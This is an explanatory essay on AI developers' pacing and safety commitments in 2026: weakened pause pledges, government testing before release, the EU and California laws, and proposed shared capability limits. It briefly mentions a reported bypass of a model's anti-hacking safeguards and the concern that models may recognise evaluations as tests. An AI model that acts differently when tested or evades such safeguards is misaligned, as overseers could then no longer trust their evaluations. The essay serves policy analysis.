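In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it could not make its models safe enough. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe. Gan's model only partly supports this argument, because one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule but still achieves something. A promise to pause also gives employees and outsiders a standard to hold the company to.

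Five months later the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, published its assessment of nine companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds, and accused them of "moving the goalposts".

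Seven outside reviewers graded the companies, relying largely on public documents. Several reviewers share the institute's concerns, and four companies did not answer its survey. Mistral objected that the method penalized companies that publish their models' weights. The grades therefore depend a good deal on the reviewers' views, but anyone can check whether a company has changed its written commitments. Companies seem to have followed each other in weakening at least their commitments to pause.

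Anthropic still postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. It also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei said the wait could grow.

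These decisions are good evidence that a leading company can slow down a little without waiting for its rivals. The 14 days also give staff time to test a model before it starts speeding up research. But the wait covers only one use of the model, and Anthropic can shorten it whenever it likes. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require all companies to wait 60 to 90 days, much longer than Anthropic now waits on its own.

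### Government testing before release

The US government intervened in two releases in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, reportedly after Amazon found a way past the safeguards against using the model for hacking, the government barred non-US citizens from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos. Anthropic could not tell which users were citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic had worked with it on a better system for blocking attempts to bypass the safeguards (Center for AI Safety, *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*).

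The government also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 so that evaluators could test it before the public got it. OpenAI complied and opened the model to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June, but said it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

Both interventions allowed time to find or fix problems, which disclosure alone would not have done. Each also put the burden on a single company. Anthropic's newest model was unavailable to the public for nearly three weeks, and the company complained that the weakness was narrow and gave attackers no more help than other public models did. Both companies asked for a more consistent process. If every developer had to go through the same tests, waiting for the tests would put a company less far behind its rivals.

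The government's next step was voluntary. Goryachev (2026), in the personal blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, says officials met four companies in early August to review a plan for government testing up to 30 days before release. Because "up to" sets no minimum, a company could follow the plan by handing over its model a few days before launch. By contrast, the Air Force was supposed to have at least 30 days to review hazardous tests during Apollo.

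On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document sets out four layers of checks on the companies' work, including outside testing and supervision by independent boards. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed, so each company gains as much from hurrying as before. The accord may bring in more testers, but it does not guarantee them time to test.

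An evaluator's power to stop a release matters more. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that the evaluator lacks this power under a plan OpenAI published in June 2026. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a release that failed its tests. Amodei compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airplanes.

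The power to block releases would protect testing time if evaluators could also use it on a model whose tests were unfinished, because skipping a test would no longer get the model out sooner. Without that power, evaluators can object, but the company can still release the model. However, blocking might lead developers to train their models to pass the official tests. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics also warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

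### Legal duties in the EU and California

The European Union's AI Act requires testing as well as disclosure. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can fine a developer and can ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the Act sets no minimum testing period, so a developer can still shorten its testing if regulators accept the result.

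California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, relies more on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report on a new model by the time they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but they do not need the state's approval to release a model. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework.

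A company that had voluntarily promised four weeks of outside testing could therefore face a fine for allowing only one. But the company writes the framework, so it might avoid promising a number of weeks, and it can change the framework later if it publishes its reasons. An exception based on what competitors do would also become part of the framework the company has to follow.

Disclosure can still help indirectly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies find it easier to hold back when they can see each other's progress. Early reports on models still in internal use help more with this than reports published only at release.

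### Common limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that people need such limits to stay in control, but that competition drives progress and prevents a concentration of power. Altman said the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew and people became more capable.

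OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested a way to measure progress. During the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how bad its predictions are. Companies could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

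A limit tied to a milestone could protect testing time better than a fixed wait, which ends after 60 or 90 days whether or not the testers have finished. The company would have to keep working until it had the evidence. It would also have a strong reason to decide it had reached the milestone, so somebody else would need to check. That person would rely partly on evaluations that the models might recognize as tests.

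Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published his company's own loss figures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. He also thinks companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit on loss would push them toward more reinforcement learning. A model could stay within the limit after its first stage of training and still become much more dangerous in the next.

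To protect testing time, companies would have to go beyond publishing loss figures and agree on the limits and on what happens when one of them reaches a limit first. Under an earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, all leading developers would pause certain work if evaluations found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The company that found the problem would not have to stop alone. But a company might hesitate to look for problems that would stop the whole industry, so outsiders would need to run some of the evaluations.

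Companies that agree to slow down together also risk trouble with competition regulators, who normally try to stop rivals from coordinating. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends that governments create specific ways for companies to cooperate on safety that still serve the goals of competition policy.
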